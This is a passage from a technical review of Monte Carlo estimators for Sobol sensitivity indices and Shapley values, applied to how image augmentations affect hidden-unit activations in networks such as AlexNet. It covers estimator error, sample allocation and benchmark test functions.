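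For smooth functions, the error of an average over such points can shrink almost in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for random points. But the activation is not a smooth function of class or order. One can choose a class by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal pieces, but the activation may jump at every cut because neighbouring class numbers can stand for very different objects.

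Spreading the rows evenly still helps with each discrete variable by itself. With $N = 2^{17}$, the largest value in the study, every class gets about 131 rows, give or take one or two, whereas with random draws the counts would typically be off by 11. But set 2 has 1,000 classes, two partitions and 5,040 orders, which make about ten million combinations, so most combinations never occur in $A$. I therefore expect little gain for interactions that involve class and order, and $1/\sqrt{N}$ is the safer assumption for the error.

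### What SALib computes

Kharyuk and colleagues say they used SALib for sampling but don't give the formulas for their estimators. If they also used SALib's analysis function, they estimated first-order indices with the 2010 product formula and total indices with half the mean squared difference. Comments in the function's source code credit both formulas to the 2010 paper, but the one for total indices is Jansen's, as the university handout *Saltelli Algorithm* records.

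Before computing the indices, SALib subtracts the mean from the outputs and divides by their standard deviation. It also computes 95% confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws $N$ whole rows at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the index. Drawing whole rows keeps the pairs together. SALib does this 100 times and sets the half-width of the interval to 1.96 times the standard deviation of the results.

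These intervals treat the rows as independent, but points in a Sobol sequence are not independent. Where the points' even spread reduces the error, the interval will usually be too wide. With only 100 repeats, the half-width is uncertain by about 7%.

### The error of a small index

Most first-order indices in a large map are likely to be small, so the error near zero matters most. Suppose $x_i$ has no first-order effect, and subtract the mean from the activation. Each term in the 2010 formula is then a product of two factors. The activation $f(B_n)$ has a mean square of $V$, and the difference $f(A_n^{(i)}) - f(A_n)$ has a mean square of $2T_iV$, by Jansen's argument. If the sizes of the two factors are unrelated, their product has a mean square of $2T_iV^2$. Dividing by $V^2$ and averaging over $N$ independent rows gives

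$$\text{standard error of } \hat S_i \approx \sqrt{\frac{2T_i}{N}}.$$

This is an approximation, because the sizes of the two factors may be related through $x_i$, which $B$ and $A^{(i)}$ share. It is exact for the pure interaction $f = ab$, where $f(B_n)^2$ is always 1.

With $N = 1{,}024$ and a total index of 0.5, the standard error is 0.031, so a true first-order index of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero. With a total index of 0.02, the standard error is only 0.006. The first-order estimate is therefore noisier for an augmentation that acts mainly through interactions than for one that has almost no effect.

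Subtracting the mean is essential. Without this step, a mean of $\mu$ raises the mean square of $f(B_n)$ from $V$ to $V + \mu^2$, and the number of rows needed for the same precision grows by a factor of $1 + \mu^2/V$. A unit whose mean is three times its standard deviation would need ten times as many rows. Outside the final layer, the activations in this study come after a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their means are usually well above zero.

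A test function in Owen's *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2012) provides a check on this factor. The function has a mean of 27 and a variance of about 1.42, which gives a predicted factor of 515. Owen compared the product formula with and without the true mean subtracted from $f(B_n)$ and found a factor of 518 for the function's smallest first-order index.

Janon, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators*, study an older approach that estimates the covariance of $f(B_n)$ and $f(A_n^{(i)})$ directly, without using $f(A_n)$. They prove that the error is approximately normal for large $N$, provided the activation's fourth moment (the mean of its fourth power) is finite, and they derive the variance. When the first-order index is zero and the paired activations are independent, their formula gives a standard error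 of $1/\sqrt{N}$, whatever the total index. In this case, the 2010 formula is thus more precise when $T_i$ is below one half and less precise when it is above.

Janon and colleagues also prove that one of their two estimators is optimal for large $N$ among estimators that use only the pairs. This result does not apply to the 2010 formula, which uses a third activation. *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes* (2013) describes occasional inaccuracy for small indices as the main weakness of the covariance approach.

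Jansen's first-order formula does even worse for unimportant variables. If $x_i$ has no effect, $A^{(i)}$ and $A$ give identical activations, and the 2010 formula returns exactly zero. In the same case, Jansen's formula subtracts one noisy estimate of the variance from another, which leaves a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/N}$ if the activations are normally distributed.

Making both factors small improves the estimate. Owen does this with a third random matrix, but the second-order runs already include the necessary evaluations. Let $p_n = f(A_n) - f(A_n^{(i)})$ and $q_n = f(B_n^{(i)}) - f(B_n)$. Both are the effect of the same change in $x_i$, with different values of the other inputs. The mean of $p_nq_n$ is $2V_i$, and its error shrinks in proportion to $T_i$ rather than $\sqrt{T_i}$. The means of $p_n^2$ and $q_n^2$ are both $2T_iV$. Since $2p_nq_n$ cannot exceed $p_n^2 + q_n^2$, a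 first-order estimate built from the products cannot exceed a total estimate built from the squares.

*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) introduces two symmetrical estimators with this guarantee, which require $2N(d+1)$ runs. This equals $N(2d+2)$, so Kharyuk and colleagues could have obtained the better estimates with no extra forward passes.

### Negative estimates and near-silent units

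An estimated share of variance can be negative, as the $-8$ from the toy unit suggests, even though the true share cannot. If a first-order index is zero and $N$ is large, about half of all samples will give a negative estimate. A negative value within a few standard errors of zero is therefore not a sign of a bug. Replacing negative values with zero makes a map look tidier but biases it upwards. For a true index of zero, the average result becomes 0.4 standard errors. Jansen's total estimate is never negative because it is an average of squares.

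Units that almost always output zero cause a worse problem. If a unit outputs 1 for one image in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and $N = 1{,}024$, the rows of $A$ and $B$ together contain an average of about two images that activate it. In about 13% of samples they contain none, so the estimated variance is zero and the ratio is undefined.

When the unit does fire, the estimates vary widely. Its estimated total index is the number of rows in which exactly one of $A$ and $A^{(i)}$ activates it, divided by the number of activating images in $A$ and $B$. Three such rows and two activating images would give 1.5, which is impossible for a share. The first-order estimate is nearly always close to zero, but a single row in which the unit fires for $B$ and for just one of $A$ and $A^{(i)}$ moves it by about 1 in either direction. The square-root formula still gives the right standard error, but the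 errors are far from normally distributed, so "plus or minus two standard errors" means very little.

If a unit is constant across $A$ and $B$ but fires somewhere in the mixed matrices, SALib issues a warning and returns zero for the unit's first-order and total indices. On a map, that zero could be misread as evidence that no augmentation affects the unit. If the unit is silent in every run, SALib divides zero by zero when it standardises the outputs, and the result is "not a number". Leaving both kinds of unit blank on the map would be safer.

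### One set of passes for all units

The matrices describe only the images, so the same $N(2d+2)$ forward passes are enough for one unit or 1.5 million activations, and extra activations add only arithmetic. pygpc's *sobol saltelli*, a similar function in another Python package, takes a table with one column per output and estimates the indices for all columns together.

A program doesn't have to store all the activations, because the estimators are averages. It can process one row's images together, add the products and squares to running totals, and discard the activations. For first-order and total indices, it needs three totals per variable (the products, the differences and the squared differences) plus two for the mean and variance, or 32 numbers per activation in set 2. The total of the differences lets the program subtract the mean afterwards. Janon and colleagues recommend formulas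 that subtract the mean first, because this reduces rounding error. They also mention compensated summation, which keeps track of the digits lost in each addition.

The drawback is that the units also share their sampling errors. If $B$ happens to pair dark images with unusual classes, every unit that responds to both will be off in a related way. For two activations $f$ and $g$ with no first-order effect of $x_i$, the reasoning behind the standard error gives

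$$\text{correlation of errors} \approx \rho(f, g) \times \rho(\Delta f, \Delta g),$$

where $\rho(f, g)$ is the correlation between the activations and $\rho(\Delta f, \Delta g)$ is the correlation between their changes when only $x_i$ changes. Neighbouring positions in a unit's grid see overlapping parts of the image, so both correlations can be high. If both are 0.9, the errors have a correlation of 0.81, and a smooth bright patch on a sensitivity map may be a single error repeated across neighbouring positions.

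For the same reason, averaging over positions helps less than the number of positions suggests. A unit at AlexNet's first checkpoint has 729 positions. Averaging over them would divide the standard error by 27 if their errors were independent, but would reduce it by only 29% if every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5.

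## Estimating Shapley values for every unit

The Sobol estimators compare a few matrices, one or two for each variable. Shapley values need more, because a variable's value depends on how much variance it adds to every possible set of the others. The ten variables of augmentation set 2 form 1,022 sets, excluding the empty set and the full one. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm that samples these sets instead of going through all of them. It adds variables one at a time in random order, like members joining a team in Shapley's picture. The sample counts of Kharyuk and colleagues are also divided into random orders, outer samples and inner samples.

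### One order, step by step

The algorithm gives each set of variables $u$ a cost,

$$c(u) = E\big[V(f \mid x_{\sim u})\big],$$

where $x_{\sim u}$ means all the variables outside $u$. The cost is the variance that remains, on average, after one fixes everything outside the set. For a single variable, it is the numerator of the total index. The empty set costs nothing and the full set costs $V(f)$.

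1. Draw a random order of the variables, and start with the first one as the set $u$.
2. Draw values for all the variables outside $u$. This is an *outer sample*.
3. Hold those values fixed, draw the variables in $u$ several times, and run the network on each draw. These are the *inner samples*. The variance of the resulting activations, averaged over the outer samples if there are several, estimates $c(u)$.
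4. Credit the variable that has just joined with the increase in cost since the previous step.
5. Add the next variable to $u$ and return to step 2 with fresh samples. When the last variable joins, use the total variance, which comes from a separate sample.
6. Repeat with new orders, average each variable's credits, and divide by the total variance.

The toy unit with a third input, $f = 2a + b + 2ab + 3c$, has a total variance of 18. Suppose the random order is $a$, $c$, $b$, with one outer sample and three inner samples per step:

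| Free variables | Fixed values | Activations | Estimated cost | True cost | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b = 1$, $c = -1$ | 2, −6, 2 | 21.3 | 8 | 21.3 to $a$ |
| $a$, $c$ | $b = -1$ | 2, −4, 2 | 12 | 17 | −9.3 to $c$ |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | none | | 18 | 18 | 6 to $b$ |

With the true costs, the credits in this order would be 8, 9 and 1. The estimates are far off, and one is negative. They still add up to 18 because the calculation adds each intermediate cost once and subtracts it once. Over many orders, the average credits approach 6 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and 9 for $c$, which are shares of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

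As with the Sobol indices, the same forward passes serve every unit in the network.

### Why use the remaining variance

The general formula for Shapley values uses a different quantity, the explained variance $\mathrm{val}(v) = V(E[f \mid x_v])$. The two are linked by

$$c(u) = V(f) - \mathrm{val}(\sim u),$$

since the variance that the fixed variables don't explain is the variance that remains. A variable's credit in one order, measured by cost, therefore equals its credit in the reverse order, measured by explained variance. In the two-input toy unit, the cost rises from 0 to 8 when $a$ joins first. The explained variance also rises by 8, from 1 to 9, when $a$ joins last. All orders are equally likely, so both quantities give the same average.

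They differ in how easy they are to estimate. The obvious way to estimate the explained variance with two loops is to fix $x_v$, average a few activations, repeat for other values of $x_v$, and take the variance of the averages. But an average of $N_I$ activations still contains noise, which inflates the result by $E[V(f \mid x_v)]/N_I$. With three inner samples, a set that explains nothing would appear to explain a third of the variance. After one averages over orders, the expected share becomes

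$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N_I}\right) Sh_i + \frac{1}{N_I} \cdot \frac{1}{d},$$

so all the shares move towards equality. With ten variables and three inner samples, a true share of 0.70 would come out at 0.50 and a true share of 0 at 0.03, however many orders one used.

Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018) point out in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* that the cost estimator is unbiased for any number of inner samples above one, because it uses the ordinary sample variance, which divides by $N_I - 1$. They also tested an unbiased estimator of the explained variance that multiplies two activations sharing $x_v$, much like the first-order Sobol estimator. It was noisier than the cost estimator in their experiments. Even for the sum of two independent Gaussian inputs, its variance is several times larger for the same number of runs.

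### Orders, outer samples and inner samples

Suppose the algorithm uses $m$ orders, with $N_O$ outer samples at each step and $N_I$ inner samples for each outer one. If the total variance is known, a variable's average credit has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{inner}}}{N_O}\right).$$

For $a$ in the two-input toy unit, $\sigma^2_{\text{order}}$ is 4, because the true credit is 8 in one order and 4 in the other. The outer part is 40. For example, when only $a$ is free, the remaining variance is 0 or 16 depending on $b$, and a single outer sample gives only one of these values. The inner part is about 28 with three inner samples, mostly because all three draws of $a$ may be the same.

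More inner samples reduce only the inner part. They can't make up for having tried few orders or few settings of the fixed variables:

| Inner samples | Variance from one order | Variance × forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128.5 | 257 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 217 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 232 |
| 16 | 44.7 | 715 |
| Unlimited | 44.0 | unlimited |

The number of passes needed for a given precision is proportional to the last column, so lower values are better. Three inner samples are the best choice for this unit. Adding a second order would be slightly better than adding a second outer sample per step, because a new order reduces all three parts of the error.

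This agrees with Song and colleagues' recommendation, reported by Iooss and Prieur, to use one outer sample, three inner samples and as many random orders as possible. Broto and colleagues prove the recommendation of one outer sample for any unbiased cost estimator. Kharyuk and colleagues instead used at most 256 orders but up to 64 outer and 16 inner samples per step. For the toy unit, that allocation needs about 22 times as many passes to reach the same precision.

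*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) gives the number of runs as $N_v + m(d-1)N_O N_I$, where $N_v$ is the size of the separate sample for the total variance. Iooss and Prieur used the recommended allocation with 10,000 orders on an 11-input model of an ultrasonic weld inspection. This took about 300,000 runs and gave 95% intervals about four percentage points wide.

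This was feasible because a fast statistical approximation replaced the real simulator after 500 runs. The same approach is less attractive for units because each activation would need its own approximation.

Iooss and Prieur also cite a bound from Song and colleagues, that the variance of a share is at most $1/m$ with $m$ orders. This is reasonable for the error from the choice of orders, since a credit based on true costs always lies between zero and the total variance. It can't hold for the error from sampling within each step. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for one image in a thousand and 0 otherwise. When every variable that matters to the unit is free, three inner samples usually give an estimated cost of zero. About 0.3% of the time, one of them makes the unit fire, and the estimate jumps to 1/3, 333 times the true value. The estimate's standard deviation is 18 times the total variance.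 If a credit depended on such an estimate in every order, the share would still have a standard deviation of about 0.18 after 10,000 orders, whereas the bound implies at most 0.01.

### Parameters or augmentations as players

Judging by their sample counts, Kharyuk and colleagues probably treated individual switches and parameters as the players in their calculation. They write that they "combined" the inner variables to get values for whole augmentations, but give no formula. Presumably they added up the values of each augmentation's variables, since the values are shares of one total.

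The choice of players changes the answer. Suppose augmentation P has one parameter, $p$, augmentation Q has two, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and a unit's activation is

$$f = p\,q_1 q_2,$$

where each parameter is independently $+1$ or $-1$. All the variance comes from a single three-way interaction. If the parameters are the players, each gets 1/3, and adding them up gives P a share of 1/3 and Q a share of 2/3. If the augmentations are the players, the interaction involves two players and each gets 1/2.

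For independent parameters, summing divides each interaction among the augmentations in proportion to the number of parameters each contributes, which favours augmentations with many parameters. The two methods agree on interactions within a single augmentation and on those where every augmentation involved contributes the same number of parameters.

The difference could easily matter for erasing. Whether the rectangle covers the part of the image that a unit responds to depends jointly on all four of its parameters. Suppose covering that part affects the unit for some classes but not others, and that this effect is a pure interaction between the four parameters and class. If we ignore the switch, summing the parameters' Shapley values would give erasing 4/5 of the variance and class 1/5, although neither has any effect without the other.

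The parameters' Shapley values alone are not enough to correct this afterwards. The function $f = p + q_1 + q_2$ also gives each parameter 1/3, but here the correct values are 1/3 for P and 2/3 for Q, because each parameter acts separately.

If each augmentation is treated as a player, the result doesn't depend on how one describes the augmentations. For example, a programmer could number all the possible ellipses for the local blur and draw one number instead of five parameters. The images would have the same distribution and the unit would respond as before, so the blur's share as a single player would stay the same, but the sum of its parameters' shares could change. Economists group parameters for a similar purpose. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) uses groups as players to divide the difference between two versions of an economic model,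 such as one for China and one for the United States, among the model's components.

Grouping requires only a small change to the algorithm of Song and colleagues. The random order lists augmentations instead of parameters, and each step frees all the parameters of one augmentation. Grouping also reduces the number of players from 15 to 8 in set 1 and from 20 to 10 in set 2. Keeping the parameters as players gives the same result if the algorithm uses only orders in which each augmentation's parameters are adjacent.

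The unresolved choice of photograph adds another distortion. If the program picks a new photograph for every pass, some variance remains even when all the listed variables are fixed. The algorithm starts from zero, so the first variable in each order is credited with this variance. Over many orders, it spreads equally over all the players. If it makes up 30% of the total, each of the 20 players in set 2 gets an extra 1.5 percentage points. Local blur, which has six players counting its switch, would gain 9 points, while horizontal flip, which has only a switch, would gain 1.5. If the players were augmentations instead of variables, each augmentation would gain 3 points.

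### Getting more from each pass

In the algorithm of Song and colleagues, each estimated cost contributes to the Shapley values of only two variables, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Broto and colleagues instead estimate the cost of every set and use each estimate for all the Shapley values, with the weights from the general formula. They give each set size about the same total number of samples. With ten variables, there are 10 sets of size one and 252 of size five, so each set of size one gets about 25 times as many samples as each set of size five. In their test with ten correlated inputs, this method was more accurate than random orders for the same number of runs.

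The number of sets doubles with each additional player, so the method depends heavily on grouping. With one outer and three inner samples per set, using the ten variables of set 2 as players takes 3,066 passes, while 20 players would take more than three million. Memory is not a serious obstacle. The estimate for each set enters each Shapley value with a fixed weight, so a program can add it to ten running totals per activation and then discard it.

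Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, also work with sets instead of orders. Ten variables have 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 sets, so an algorithm that goes through all the orders visits the same sets repeatedly. Broto and colleagues note that such an algorithm takes more than ten minutes for ten inputs, even when a formula gives the conditional variances immediately. Plischke and colleagues report that their approach reduces the computation for $k$ inputs from $k! \cdot k$ to $2^k$.

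Shapley values can be computed with the *Möbius inverse*, which subtracts from each set's value whatever its smaller subsets account for. For independent inputs, the remainders are the partial variances, and dividing each one equally among the inputs in its set gives the Shapley values. The same calculation can also give each interaction its own value, called a Shapley-Owen effect. These effects distinguish $f = a + b$ from $f = ab$, which have identical ordinary Shapley values.

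For independent inputs, Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, gives a method that needs only $d + 1$ passes per order. It draws two independent sets of input values, $x$ and $y$, and turns $x$ into $y$ by replacing one variable at a time in random order. By Jansen's argument, half the squared difference between the current activation and the starting one estimates the cost of the variables replaced so far. Each variable's credit is the change in this number when its turn comes:

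$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(z_{\text{after}})\big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(z_{\text{before}})\big)^2,$$

where $z_{\text{before}}$ and $z_{\text{after}}$ are the inputs before and after the replacement.

For the two-input toy unit, let $x$ have $a = -1$, $b = 1$ and let $y$ have $a = 1$, $b = -1$. If we replace $a$ first and then $b$, the activation goes from $-3$ to $5$ to $-1$. Half the squared difference from the starting activation goes from 0 to 32 to 2, so $a$ gets a credit of 32 and $b$ gets $-30$. As before, a single credit can be far from the correct value, but the average is correct.

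Successive costs share activations, so part of their noise cancels in the difference. A variable that has no effect on the unit always gets exactly zero credit, whereas separate samples for each cost would give it a noisy credit. With an inert third input added to the two-input toy unit, Song and colleagues' algorithm, using one outer and three inner samples, leaves an error of about 0.9 in that input's share after one order and 0.03 after 1,000.

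Goda's method has a smaller advantage for variables that affect the output. For $a$ in the two-input unit, it does worse than the method of Song and colleagues, with a variance of 172 per order compared with 72, when both use three passes per order. With eight inert inputs added, Goda's method takes 11 passes per order and the other takes 27, and Goda's estimate for $a$ has about a quarter less variance for the same number of passes.

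Goda's method also provides confidence intervals with almost no extra computation. Each order uses new, independent draws, so the standard error can be computed from the spread of the credits, and a program only has to keep a running total of their squares. The method requires independent inputs, and the switched scheme meets this requirement if each augmentation, with its switch and parameters, counts as one variable.

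### When the inputs depend on each other

The inner loop is harder when inputs depend on each other. At each step, the algorithm has to draw the free variables from their distribution given the fixed ones, for any set of fixed variables that a random order may produce. Broto and colleagues developed a method for analysts who have only a sample of observed inputs. It takes one observation, finds the others whose values for the fixed variables are closest, and treats these neighbours as if they were the inner samples.

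One version reuses the outputs already computed for the neighbours, so it needs no new runs. In principle, it could estimate Shapley values from any large batch of augmented images with saved activations. But there are so many classes and orders of application that the nearest neighbours would often differ in one or the other even when both were supposed to be fixed. Broto and colleagues' method allows such categorical variables, but their proof of how fast the error shrinks covers only continuous ones.

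The most recent work also focuses on conditional sampling. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the required distribution through a long series of small random changes. Stopping such a chain early normally leaves a bias, which Hirono and Goda remove by running pairs of linked chains. They also cite recent work by Wang that draws conditional samples with generative models, including diffusion models.

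Kharyuk and colleagues don't need such elaborate methods, because they designed the input distribution themselves. But their calculation still faces a difficulty that Hirono and Goda point out. Being able to generate the variables in their natural order is not enough, because a random order may fix any of them first. Kharyuk and colleagues describe drawing each switch first and then the parameters. When switches and parameters are separate players, some steps fix the angle of rotation and leave the switch free. Redrawing the switch would then sometimes produce an upright image, which the switched scheme does not allow for that angle. The paper does not specify how the program handles this case. The case never arises if the switch and the angle form a single player, because the program then always draws them together.

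## Accuracy on test functions with known answers

Because nobody knows the true Sobol indices or Shapley values of a unit in a trained network, statisticians measure the error of their estimators on functions simple enough that they can calculate both exactly by hand.

### Two standard functions

The most widely used one, according to Iooss and Prieur, is the Ishigami function,

$$f = \sin x_1 + 7 \sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\, x_3^4 \sin x_1,$$

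where the three inputs are independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Since $x_3$ appears only in a product with $\sin x_1$, which averages to zero, it has no main effect. The function has just three partial variances: 4.35 for $x_1$, 6.13 for $x_2$ and 3.37 for $x_1$ and $x_3$ together. They add up to 13.84.

| | First-order index | Shapley value | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.314 | 0.436 | 0.558 |
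| $x_2$ | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

The most important input is $x_2$ by the first-order index and $x_1$ by the total index, while their Shapley values are nearly tied.

Sobol's *g-function* multiplies all its inputs together, so it contains every possible interaction:

$$f = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|4x_i - 2| + a_i}{1 + a_i}.$$

The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a larger $a_i$ makes $x_i$ less important. The main effect of $x_i$ has variance $V_i = 1/(3(1+a_i)^2)$, and the partial variance of any set is the product of its members' $V_i$. A common version has eight inputs:

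| | $a_i$ | First-order index | Shapley value | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.716 | 0.752 | 0.787 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.179 | 0.210 | 0.242 |
| $x_3$ | 4.5 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| $x_4$ | 9 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| $x_5$ to $x_8$, each | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

### Which formula for the total index

An estimator can do well on two functions because they happen to suit it. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) therefore generated their test functions at random in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Each input was assigned one of ten curves, including a straight line, a wave, a curve with a sudden jump and one with no effect. Each test function was the sum of these curves and some products of two or three of them, with random weights drawn so that a few inputs caused most of the variance.

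They also randomised the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000), the distributions of the inputs, and whether the points were random or from a Sobol sequence. In all, they ran 18,432 simulations and compared eight estimators.

These functions are too complicated to solve by hand, so the "true" indices are estimates computed with Jansen's formula from 2,048 rows. That could favour Jansen's formula slightly, but the estimates under test used far fewer rows, for example about 91 for 1,000 runs on ten inputs.

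Puy and colleagues scored each estimator by the correlation between its ranking of the inputs and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and $-1$ the reverse. Four estimators had a median of about 0.9, including Jansen's formula, which SALib uses, a covariance formula that Janon and colleagues studied, and the symmetrical estimator from 2020. Three others had a median of about 0.35, and the last had a median of about 0.2. Jansen's formula ranked the inputs almost perfectly with 40 to 60 runs per input, which means roughly 40 to 60 rows.

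The fourth estimator that ranked the inputs well, by Razavi and Gupta, was much worse at estimating the values of the indices. Puy and colleagues attribute this to a bias that raises all the estimates together without changing their order.

One of the weak formulas comes from a 2008 textbook by Saltelli and colleagues. It takes an average product from matrix $B$ but the mean and variance from matrix $A$, an inconsistency that Saltelli and colleagues corrected in 2010. If an input has no effect, the formula reduces to the difference between the mean squares of $f$ in the two matrices, divided by the variance. For an inert fourth input added to the Ishigami function, the standard error is 0.11 at $N = 1{,}024$. Jansen's formula gives exactly zero for the same input.

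The best estimators lost accuracy when the inputs had strongly skewed distributions, but the proportion of interactions in the function made no difference. Skewed inputs are a minor concern for the all-applied scheme, which draws most parameters uniformly. The switched scheme puts much of the probability on a single value, "no change", and Puy and colleagues did not test such distributions. Points from a Sobol sequence gave more accurate values than random points for every estimator except Razavi and Gupta's.

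### Values, rankings and negligible inputs

The number of rows needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models* (Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of convergence. The *values* have converged when the indices stop changing, the *ranking* when the order of the inputs stops changing, and the *screening* when the division into influential and negligible inputs stops changing.

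On the Ishigami function, ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ by total index takes far fewer rows than estimating the index of $x_1$ precisely. With $N$ independent random rows and a known total variance, Jansen's formula has a standard error of $1.51/\sqrt{N}$ for the total index of $x_1$ and $0.49/\sqrt{N}$ for that of $x_2$. It would rank the two inputs wrongly about 12% of the time with 256 rows and about 1% of the time with 1,024. Narrowing the 95% interval for $x_1$ to a width of 0.05 takes about 14,000 rows. The estimate for an inert input is correctly zero from the first row.

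Sarrazin and colleagues studied three models of river flow, whose true indices are unknown. They judged convergence by bootstrapping, with these criteria:

- The values have converged when the widest 95% interval is narrower than 0.05.
- The ranking has converged when resamples disagree by less than one position on average, with more weight on the important inputs.
- Screening has converged when the intervals are narrower than 0.05 for all inputs whose index is below 0.05.

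For total indices, the required base sample sizes were:

| Model | Inputs | Ranking | Screening | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyMod | 5 | 500 | all inputs influential | 50,000 |
| HBV | 13 | 7,500 | 17,500 | 30,000 |
| SWAT | 50 | 2,500 | 4,000 | more than 10,000 |

The ranking converged first, then the screening, then the values. For first-order indices, the ranking also converged before the values. In HyMod, for example, the ranking converged with 200 rows and the values with 30,000.

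These sample sizes are probably larger than a study using Jansen's formula would need. Sarrazin and colleagues computed total indices with a formula that Puy and colleagues later found to be weak. On the Ishigami function, that formula needs about 74,000 rows to narrow the interval for an inert input to 0.05. This may be why screening took so long in the river models. Even after screening converged, some estimated total indices were slightly negative, which cannot happen with Jansen's formula.

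The study's other findings depend less on the formula. The number of inputs did not predict how many rows were needed, since the ranking converged sooner for the 50 inputs of SWAT than for the 13 of HBV. Sarrazin and colleagues explain that a ranking converges slowly when the influential inputs have similar indices. They therefore advise checking convergence in each new case instead of relying on a published sample size.

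A common rule treats an input as negligible if its total index is below 0.01. In a test on SWAT, fixing all the inputs below this threshold clearly changed the distribution of the output, so the threshold was too high. In the g-function, $x_4$ has a total index of 0.0105, so the rule would only just classify it as influential. Jansen's formula can measure such a small index well, with a standard error of about 0.0007 at $N = 1{,}024$.

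### Tests of the Shapley estimators

Iooss and Prieur tested two algorithms by Song and colleagues, one that goes through every order of the inputs and one that samples orders at random. The first test function, $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, has exact answers even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.9. The inputs are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2.

| | Shapley value, no correlation | Shapley value, correlation 0.9 |
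|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| $x_3$ | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Correlation more than doubles the share of $x_2$, although the function is unchanged. With correlation, $x_2$ has a first-order index of 0.82 and a total index of 0.02. The estimates from both algorithms approached the exact Shapley values as the samples grew. For the algorithm that uses random orders, Iooss and Prieur increased the number of orders from 50 to 10,000, which raised the number of runs from 300 to 60,000, not counting those for the total variance.

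With correlated inputs, a Shapley value can exceed both Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur show that this happens to $x_3$ in $f = x_1 + x_2 x_3$, with standard Gaussian inputs, when the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is between about 0.655 and 0.775. A Shapley estimate outside the range between the two indices is therefore not necessarily an error.

They also ran the Ishigami function with a correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$, using about 730,000 runs for each algorithm. No exact values are available for this case, so they compared the two algorithms with each other and found similar results. This is a weaker check because both algorithms estimate the remaining variance in the same way, from three inner samples, so any mistake in that step would affect both.

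When the inputs of the Ishigami function are independent, the errors can be calculated exactly. Goda used this function and the g-function to compare a newer algorithm, which replaces one input at a time, with that of Song and colleagues. For the Ishigami function, a standard error of 0.01 takes the following numbers of runs, if the total variance is known:

| | True Shapley value | Song and colleagues, random orders | Goda |
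|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.436 | 67,000 | 81,000 |
| $x_2$ | 0.442 | 54,000 | 32,000 |
| $x_3$ | 0.122 | 70,000 | 39,000 |

Goda's algorithm needs far fewer runs for two of the inputs and about a fifth more for $x_1$. Both methods need many runs, even with only three inputs.

The near-tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$ also shows that rankings can take longer to converge than values. With the 120,000 random orders that Iooss and Prieur used, each input's Shapley value would have a standard error of about 0.003, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Yet the algorithm would still wrongly rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ about 9% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the gap between them to half the gap would take about 1.5 million runs. A map of the "dominant augmentation" could therefore be unreliable for a unit that responds almost equally to blur and to erasing, even where the Shapley values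 are accurate.

### From test functions to hidden units

Most of these test functions are smooth, and all their inputs are continuous. A hidden unit, however, may output zero for most images and respond strongly to a few, and one of its inputs is categorical, with 1,000 possible classes.

These values can also be calculated exactly for a simple unit with these properties. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if the image belongs to one of 500 chosen classes and the hue shift falls in a chosen half of its range, and 0 otherwise. Class and hue then each have a first-order index of 0.33, a Shapley value of 0.5 and a total index of 0.67. For a more selective unit that responds to only 100 classes and a tenth of the hue range, and so fires for 1% of images, the corresponding values are 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91.

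| | Fires for 25% of images | Fires for 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| True total index of hue | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Standard error, $N = 1{,}024$ | 0.036 | 0.21 |
| Standard error, $N = 131{,}072$ | 0.003 | 0.019 |

The selective unit needs about 34 times as many rows as the other unit to reach the same standard error, although both combine the same two inputs in the same way. A sample large enough for one unit may therefore be far too small for another.

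Sarrazin and colleagues warn that bootstrapping can understate the uncertainty when rare inputs have large effects and the sample misses them. They saw a related problem in their own small samples, where the bootstrap intervals of some unimportant inputs widened at first as they added runs. A selective unit's interval may be narrow only because the sample contains too few images that make the unit fire.

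The random functions of Puy and colleagues resemble hidden units more closely, because some contain jumps. But each function has a single output, and the main results are medians over many functions. An estimator that ranks two augmentations in the wrong order 1% of the time would make about 2,000 mistakes across AlexNet's roughly 200,000 activations.

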